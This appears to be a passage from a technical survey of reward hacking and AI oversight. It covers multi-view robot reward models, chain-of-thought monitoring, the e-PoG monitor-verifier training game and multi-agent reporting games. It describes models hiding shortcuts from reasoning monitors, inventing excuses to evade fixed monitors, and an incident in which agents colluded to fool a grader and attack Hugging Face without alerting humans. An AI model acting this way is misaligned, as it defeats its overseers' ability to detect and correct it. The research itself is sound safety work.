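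In *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), Tan, Chen and colleagues also built a reward model that takes several camera views, because a single camera can miss fine details visible only from the robot's wrist. They report an accuracy of over 92.8% in assessing progress. The model can estimate progress both forwards from the starting scene and backwards from a picture of the goal. If the two estimates disagree, the robot gets less credit for apparent progress. This should catch some errors in unfamiliar situations, but not a mistake that affects both estimates equally. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) describes a model that gives a confidence score with each reward. The score could help when something blocks the camera, but not if the model gives high confidence to a wrong reward.

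Averaging scores across many cameras reduces the reward for fooling one of them but doesn't eliminate it. *RMTL* (2026) describes training a robot on the mean score from six fixed cameras, whose scores for the same moment often differ. If a trick raises one camera's score by 0.6 and leaves the others unchanged, the mean rises by 0.1. Training still reinforces the trick if it doesn't lower the robot's reward in some other way. Using the lowest of the six scores would remove that gain, but would penalise a robot that used no tricks whenever one camera had a poor view.

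Tu and colleagues measured accuracy on a fixed set of executions. The drawer experiments show that this isn't enough, because a reward model can be accurate overall and still reward a failure that training then makes more common. A better test would train the same policy with one camera, with averaged scores from two, and with two views processed jointly, on a task where a failure looks like success from one side. For example, a cube standing behind another can look as if it is on top. The simulator could then count how often each policy produced the illusion. If the illusion became more common with one camera and disappeared with two, that would be good evidence that the extra view makes the reward model harder to exploit. The drawer task would be a useful comparison because an extra view should help much less there.

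## Monitors and fellow players as the referee's eyes, 2025 to 2026

An agent built on a language model usually writes out its reasoning (its "chain of thought") before it acts, and the software around it logs the tools it uses. These records give the referee a second view of what the agent is doing. A person who grades the final answer rarely has time to read them, but another model can. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) had one language model read the reasoning of another while it worked on programming tasks, and look for reward hacking. Reading the reasoning can reveal far more hacking than watching only actions and outputs. GPT-4o monitored OpenAI's o3-mini effectively, although GPT-4o is the weaker model.

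Baker and colleagues warn that penalising an agent whenever its reasoning reveals a shortcut can quickly teach it to hide its intent while it continues to misbehave. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a commentary on their results, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should never use such penalties.

### Penalising the words instead of the act

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The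 share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

A monitor that relied on the model's own words would therefore have missed about one shortcut in nine at the start and more than one in three at the end. In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably made the model leave its hacking unmentioned more often. The penalty may not have caused the increase in hacking, since the quoted comparison covers only the mentions.

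An agent can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by not mentioning it. Only giving up the shortcut loses reward, so training favours not mentioning it. In the break-even rule, the chance of detection, p, was fixed, but here it falls as the agent learns, and when it reaches 0 no penalty is large enough to deter the agent.

Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy may not be enough. In the research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers trained language models in toy environments and penalised only the final output. When they penalised a model for mentioning in its output that it had cheated in a certain way, the model stopped mentioning this in its reasoning too. They suspect the same would happen in more realistic settings.

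### An agent, a monitor and a verifier

If agents learn to change how an offence looks, the monitor has to learn as well. This is the idea behind *Mitigating Agentic Deception*, the work that introduced the term "evaluation error". In it, Li and colleagues describe a game, which they call e-PoG, between an agent and a monitor:

1. The agent carries out a task, and an evaluator who sees only part of the record awards a reward.
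2. The monitor, another language model, reads the full record. It either accuses the agent of a specific deception or reports that it found none.
3. The verifier, a language model that stays fixed during training, checks the monitor's claim and gives it a score.

An ideal verifier gives 1 for an accusation that the record supports, 0 for a correct report that nothing is wrong, and −1 for anything else, including a false accusation or a missed deception. (The theory allows any scale.) Training teaches the monitor to maximise this score, V, and teaches the agent to maximise

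R_obs − λV,

where R_obs is the evaluator's reward and λ sets the size of the penalty. In football, the monitor would be a video assistant who earns a bonus for each dive they correctly identify and pays a fine for each one they miss or invent. The verifier would check whether the footage supports the assistant's claim.

Li and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can do better by changing its own. They also require the monitor to give the best possible response to every record the agent could produce, including records of things the agent doesn't currently do, because an agent in training keeps trying new behaviour and a monitor that could recognise only its current behaviour would soon be out of date. Such an equilibrium always exists when the numbers of possible actions and accusations are finite. One can find it by working backwards, first choosing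 the highest-scoring claim for each record and then the agent's best policy given those claims.

### How large a penalty, and how good a verifier

An equilibrium isn't necessarily honest. Li and colleagues prove that, with a perfect verifier, the agent will be honest if two conditions hold. Some honest policy must have the highest true return, and λ must be large enough that the average penalty for every dishonest policy exceeds that policy's extra evaluation error compared with the honest one.

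In the earlier diving example, playing on was worth 0.3 and a dive was worth −1, but the referee credited the dive with 0.88. The evaluation error is therefore 1.88 for the dive and 0 for playing on, so any λ above 1.88 guarantees honesty. A λ of 0.6 would be enough here, since a detected dive would then earn only 0.28. The theorem's bound is higher because its proof uses only the fact that the dishonest policy is no better than the honest one, not how much worse it is.

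Real verifiers make mistakes. Let ε be the largest difference, over all possible records and claims, between the verifier's average score and the correct score. The monitor's best policy is still to tell the truth if ε is below 1/2. On a clean record, a report of no deception should score 0 and a false accusation should score −1. If ε is 0.4, the verifier might score them −0.4 and −0.6, so the truthful report still scores higher. If ε is 0.6, the scores could be −0.6 and −0.4, and the monitor would learn to accuse an innocent agent.

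On a deceptive record, the right claim should score 1 and the wrong claim −1, so only an error of more than 1 could reverse their order. False accusations therefore set the limit on how unreliable the verifier can be.

Verifier errors also increase the penalty needed. With ε at 0.4, a correct accusation of diving might score only 0.6. The theorem subtracts another 0.4 because the verifier might also wrongly give honest play a positive score. That leaves 0.2, so λ must exceed 1.88/0.2 = 9.4 to guarantee honesty.

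Li and colleagues write that, for tasks with rewards between 0 and 1, any λ above 1 cancels whatever the agent gains by deception. This is true only if the monitor catches every deception and the verifier gives each accusation the highest score. Suppose deception earns 1, honesty earns 0, and the monitor catches a fraction p of deceptions. The deceptive agent then averages 1 − pλ, so if λ is 2, the monitor must catch more than half of the deceptions to make deception worse than honesty.

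### Accusations with quotations

To keep the verifier's errors small, Li and colleagues restrict what the monitor can write. In each accusation, the monitor must quote something the agent did, quote up to four pieces of evidence from the record, and explain in one sentence why the behaviour is dishonest. A wrong answer or poor work isn't grounds for an accusation.

A simple program first checks that the quotations appear word for word in the record. The verifier then reasons in writing about whether they support the explanation and chooses one of five scores, from −1 for a fabricated accusation to 1 for a clearly supported one, with 0 for an accusation that the evidence doesn't settle. The agent receives a penalty only when the score is positive, so it receives none for a false accusation that the verifier identifies as false.

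In each round of training, the monitor learns from the agent's latest attempts before the agent is updated. Li and colleagues prove that this process reaches an equilibrium if the monitor learns much faster than the agent and several other idealised conditions hold. They acknowledge that reaching one in practice is an open problem.

### Three tasks with a shortcut

They tested the method on three tasks. In a role-playing task, the agent plays a professional who has an improper goal or has made a mistake that nobody else knows about, and a user asks about it. A reward model grades the answer, and the agent can raise its grade by deceiving the user. In SearchQA, the agent answers factual questions and can consult a forbidden source that holds the correct answers. In WebShop, the agent has to buy a suitable item from 1.18 million products, and two forbidden tools make this easier.

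Li and colleagues used three small open models, Gemma-3-4B-IT, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They trained each one on the ordinary reward until it used the shortcuts, then tried to correct it. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. "Honest success" means completing the task without the forbidden source or tools.

| Training | Deceptive answers, role-playing | Forbidden source used, SearchQA | Honest success, SearchQA | Honest success, WebShop |
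|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 69.0% | 0.1% | 33.2% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary reward | 30.9% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With general safety training added | 18.1% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Agent monitors its own reasoning | 73.7% | 0.0% | 27.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed monitor, verdicts | 80.1% | 37.0% | 35.1% | 76.6% |
| Fixed monitor, accusations with quotations | 96.6% | 24.8% | 37.6% | 80.5% |
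| e-PoG | 7.2% | 0.0% | 47.4% | 85.9% |
| e-PoG with a weaker monitor | 5.6% | 0.0% | 47.8% | 85.2% |

The fixed monitor that writes accusations is e-PoG without the monitor's training, so comparing the two shows what that training adds. It made an enormous difference in role-playing, but in WebShop it added only 5.4 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Averaged across all three models, e-PoG's honest success in WebShop was 39.8 points higher than the strongest alternative's. Nearly all of this came from the two smaller models, where the advantages were 50 and 64 points. An untrained monitor may be good enough when it is fairly capable and the offence is easy to recognise, such as using a forbidden shopping tool.

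The role-playing figures are less certain because another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, decided which answers were deceptive. It agreed with people on 93.3% of 480 samples. Ordinary training drove deception to nearly 100% in SearchQA, but in role-playing it lowered Qwen3-8B's rate from 69.0% to 30.9%. This contradicts Li and colleagues' claim that such training drives deception to nearly 100% in every task.

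Honesty lowered the observed return. The reward model's average score for Qwen3-8B's answers was 3.16 after ordinary training and 2.41 after e-PoG. For Gemma, the average fell from 1.80 to −0.15. An agent trained on the reward model alone would therefore have an incentive to go back to deceiving the user.

### Why fixed monitors failed

The fixed monitor that gave verdicts seemed to work at first. Deception in role-playing and use of the forbidden source in SearchQA both declined early in training, then rose sharply. The agents had found forms of deception that the monitor didn't recognise. They invented respectable motives, blamed unrelated causes, or admitted to an act but called it an innocent mistake.

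The training method gives a lot of weight to a single deceptive attempt that escapes the monitor. It produces a group of attempts at each task, subtracts the group's average score from each one, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts in a group are deceptive and the monitor catches seven. The attempt that escaped gets a rescaled score of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. Doubling the penalty λ doubles both the gap between the raw scores and the standard deviation, so a larger penalty doesn't help in such a group. The remedy is to catch the eighth attempt or to have an honest success in the group to compare it with.

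A fixed monitor can also make concealment worse, as Google's penalty did. After ordinary training, Qwen3-4B used the forbidden source in 99.9% of SearchQA attempts and passed its answer off as the result of a normal search in 7.4%. With the fixed monitor that wrote accusations, it still used the source in 97.3% of attempts, but disguised this in 48.5%. But under the monitor that gave verdicts, Gemma used the source every time and almost never disguised it.

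Uesato and colleagues' tampering detector had failed in a similar way in 2020. Making a fixed monitor stricter is a poor solution because it penalises honest work, and the agent then learns less about the task. A monitor that keeps learning can try new accusations as the agent's behaviour changes, and the verifier confirms those the record supports. This should work as long as checking an accusation is easier than coming up with it, an assumption e-PoG shares with the pixel debate game.

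### Checking the accuser

Li and colleagues tested the verifier on SearchQA by removing one part of its design at a time.

| Verifier | Valid accusations rejected | Invalid accusations accepted | Forbidden source used after training | Honest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete design | 8.8% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 46.8% |
| No formal test of whether the quotations support the explanation | 9.0% | 4.3% | 0.1% | 41.1% |
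| No check that quotations are genuine | 2.5% | 50.6% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| No written reasoning by the verifier | 87.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Without written reasoning, the verifier rejected most valid accusations, so deception went unpunished. More surprisingly, the agent still used the forbidden source nearly every time when the quotation check was removed, even though the verifier then accepted almost every valid accusation. The verifier also accepted half of the invalid ones. If the monitor can win by inventing evidence, an honest agent may be penalized as much as a dishonest one, so honesty has no advantage. The quotation check prevented this with a simple comparison of text strings.

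The complete design's error is 0.18, well under the theoretical limit of 0.5. But Li and colleagues calculated it from average error rates, while the theorem requires every possible record and claim to stay within the limit. A verifier that is wrong 9% of the time could be wrong every time about one kind of deception, and an agent might learn to use that kind during training. This didn't happen in the experiments, but the theorem can't rule it out for other tasks and models.

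In the weaker-monitor test, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct monitored a larger and newer agent, Qwen3-8B. The weaker monitor caught less deception during training and usually needed more updates, but the final results were about as good. This is encouraging for overseeing models more capable than their monitors. But the verifier was still Qwen3-8B, so only one of the two overseers was weaker than the agent. When Li and colleagues used weaker verifiers in SearchQA, honest success fell from 46.8% to between 41% and 42%, and with Gemma as the verifier the measured error was 0.485, barely within the limit.

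Throughout these experiments, the monitor could read the full record. The call to the forbidden tool was in the log, but the evaluator had not looked at it. e-PoG therefore supplies the view the evaluator lacked. Applied to the robot hand of 2017, it would work if the record included the distance between the hand and the ball, but a monitor with only the video the evaluator saw would have no evidence to quote. The monitor would also lack evidence if the agent could act outside the log or switch it off. Belief modelling instead tries to correct the evaluator's scores using what the evaluator is known to have missed.

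### Players who see the offence

Some offences never appear in the record that a monitor reads, or get lost in a very long one, but other agents may see them during their own work. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) describes an incident from July 2026 in which some agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another during cybersecurity evaluations communicated through an unintended message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. They looked for ways to fool the automated grader, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose servers they believed might hold information about the grader.

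The agents on the board could see others planning the attack. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its agents until four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. Some agents declined to take part, but in the transcripts it reviewed, the research organisation METR found none that tried to alert a human.

Reports are useful only if somebody acts on them. Casheekar and Tangirala also mention an experiment in which 100 agents worked as a research collective to prove mathematical conjectures. Credit for each conjecture went to the first submission that an automated checker accepted. Some agents complained about fraudulent proofs, but the fraud continued. Nobody was watching for complaints at the time, and the agents couldn't remove a proof themselves.

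In an older approach, the players impose the punishment themselves. In *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), agents that followed a rule used a detector to identify those that broke it, and then boycotted them. A boycott needs no central referee, but it works only if the offender needs something from the others. A faulty detector would also lead the rule-followers to boycott innocent agents.

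Whether an agent learns to report depends on what it loses by reporting. Casheekar and Tangirala describe two recent methods in which a language model loses nothing by reporting its own misconduct. Confession training gives the model a separate reward for honestly admitting misconduct and leaves the reward for its main answer unchanged. In self-incrimination training, the agent calls a reporting tool when it acts on a hidden task, and the action still goes ahead. But an agent can lose reward if its report stops another agent's work and the whole team is rewarded for finished tasks.

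### Why a team stays silent

In Casheekar and Tangirala's game, each task has several witnesses, and a report from any of them stops it. A completed task earns the whole team a reward, safe or not. An auditor checks agents at random and fines those who stayed silent about an unsafe task, even if another witness stopped it.

Suppose one unsafe task is worth 1 to the team and has four witnesses, each of whom is fined 0.375 on average for staying silent. If all four stay silent, the team gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. If all four report, it gets 0, so reporting is the better policy. But if only one reports, the team loses the task and still incurs three fines, for a total of −1.125, so reporting helps only when the others report too.

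Language-model teams often consist of copies of one model, so Casheekar and Tangirala let the witnesses share a policy. If each stays silent with probability p and they decide independently, the team's average reward is

J(p) = p⁴ − 1.5p.

The reward is −0.5 at p = 1, about −0.69 at p = 0.9, and lowest at p ≈ 0.72. Training moves the policy in whichever direction improves the reward locally, so a team that starts above 0.72 learns to stay silent, even though it would earn more if everyone reported. With k witnesses per task, reporting becomes the best policy when the total expected fine exceeds the value of the tasks. Training can lead a team out of complete silence only if that total exceeds k times the value of the tasks, which is 4 in this example.

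Giving the witnesses separate policies and concentrating the audits on one of them lowers the total average fine needed. If that witness's average fine is 1.1, it learns to report regardless of what the others do, because its silence can never earn the team more than 1. The task then earns the team nothing, so the other three learn to report even if their average fines are tiny, and the total is only slightly above 1.1. Casheekar and Tangirala extend this reasoning to networks of overlapping tasks. They look for an order in which groups of agents will learn to report one after another, and prove that if such an order exists, exact training updates lead to universal reporting. Without such an order, a team that starts close enough to complete silence can't learn to report, leaving aside borderline cases.

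The team can also make a single random choice that all its members follow, so that either everyone reports or nobody does. The average reward is then p − 1.5p = −0.5p, which improves steadily as p falls. Changing the fine can also help. In an example with two witnesses, fining silent agents only when the unsafe task is completed removes the obstacle with the same total fine.

### Teaching silent teams to report

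Casheekar and Tangirala tested these predictions with small neural networks on 24 arrangements of 64 agents and 128 tasks. They first trained the agents without audits until each reported only about once in 80,000 decisions, then continued training with audits. Half of the situations were legitimate, and in those the agents had to let the tasks finish. A run counted as a recovery if the team completed fewer than 1% of unsafe tasks and at least 90% of legitimate ones. All teams in the table had the same audits.

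| Team | Unsafe tasks completed | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| One shared network, independent choices | 99.99% | 0 of 48 |
| Several networks, agents assigned at random | 84.79% | 0 of 48 |
| Several networks, witnesses of each task separated | 51.20% | 9 of 48 |
| One shared network, one joint choice | Under 0.01% | 48 of 48 |

Separating the witnesses helped, but most of these teams still didn't recover, even though the audits met the theoretical condition in every arrangement. One reason is that silent agents almost never report. A typical batch of 512 training games had an 82% chance of containing no report of an unsafe task, and without one, training has no example of the reward for reporting. In a subset of the arrangements, training four times as long lowered the completion rate of unsafe tasks from 42% to 27%.

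The audits in the table were also designed for teams with separated witnesses. When Casheekar and Tangirala designed audits for the randomly assigned teams as well and doubled both budgets, the advantage of separation fell from 34 percentage points to 5, and the 95% interval included zero.

The evidence for placing audits carefully is stronger. On 24 new arrangements, with witnesses separated throughout, agents still completed 57% of unsafe tasks when audits were based on the theory. They completed 99.98% when the same budget was spread evenly, and 99.6% under a method meant to make silence disadvantageous for every possible coalition of agents. As in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, the choice of whom to audit mattered as much as the number of audits.

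This auditor can establish whether an agent stayed silent about unsafe work, and it knows which situations are unsafe and who witnesses each task. When its plan had the wrong witnesses for 10% of tasks, teams with separated witnesses completed 66% of unsafe tasks instead of 51%. Reports could reduce how often an overseer has to look at the full record, but the overseer must still be able to see it when checking.

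### False reports and collusion

A referee who relies on players' reports can be deceived. In football, a player who dives is falsely reporting a foul, and gains if the referee believes it. An agent rewarded for each accusation, or competing with the agent it accuses, would have a similar incentive to make false reports.

e-PoG's reply is to make the accuser prove the claim and lose score for inventing one. In Casheekar and Tangirala's game, false reports discourage themselves, because stopping a legitimate task costs the whole team its reward. Every type of team in the table completed more than 99% of legitimate tasks. But reporting can still spread too far. In one test, Casheekar and Tangirala reset silent networks so that each agent reported 5% of the time, and quadrupled the audit budget. With the audits based on their theory, unsafe tasks all but disappeared. In all 96 runs with four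 witnesses per task, however, the teams also stopped nearly every legitimate task. All 96 runs with eight witnesses recovered properly. Casheekar and Tangirala did not isolate the reason for the difference.

The agents in this game also have no private reason to lie, because a report brings the reporter no personal reward and does no particular harm to a rival. The results therefore don't show how well the method would work among competing agents.

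The opposite danger is collusion, in which the accuser protects the offender. Casheekar and Tangirala point out that developers face this risk whenever they use one copy of an untrusted model to monitor another. e-PoG gives the monitor a reason not to collude with the agent, because the monitor loses score when it misses a deception and gains nothing from the agent's reward. That protection depends on the verifier noticing what the monitor left out, and on the monitor pursuing the score.

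Agents can stay silent without colluding, though. Those in the reporting game cannot communicate and have no agreement. They stay silent because they share a reward and a policy, so cutting off a message board like the one in July 2026 would not remove their incentive to stay silent. Making all the agents follow one joint choice removes it, but the team then reports everything or nothing, so if a situation included both safe and unsafe tasks, reporting would stop the safe ones too.
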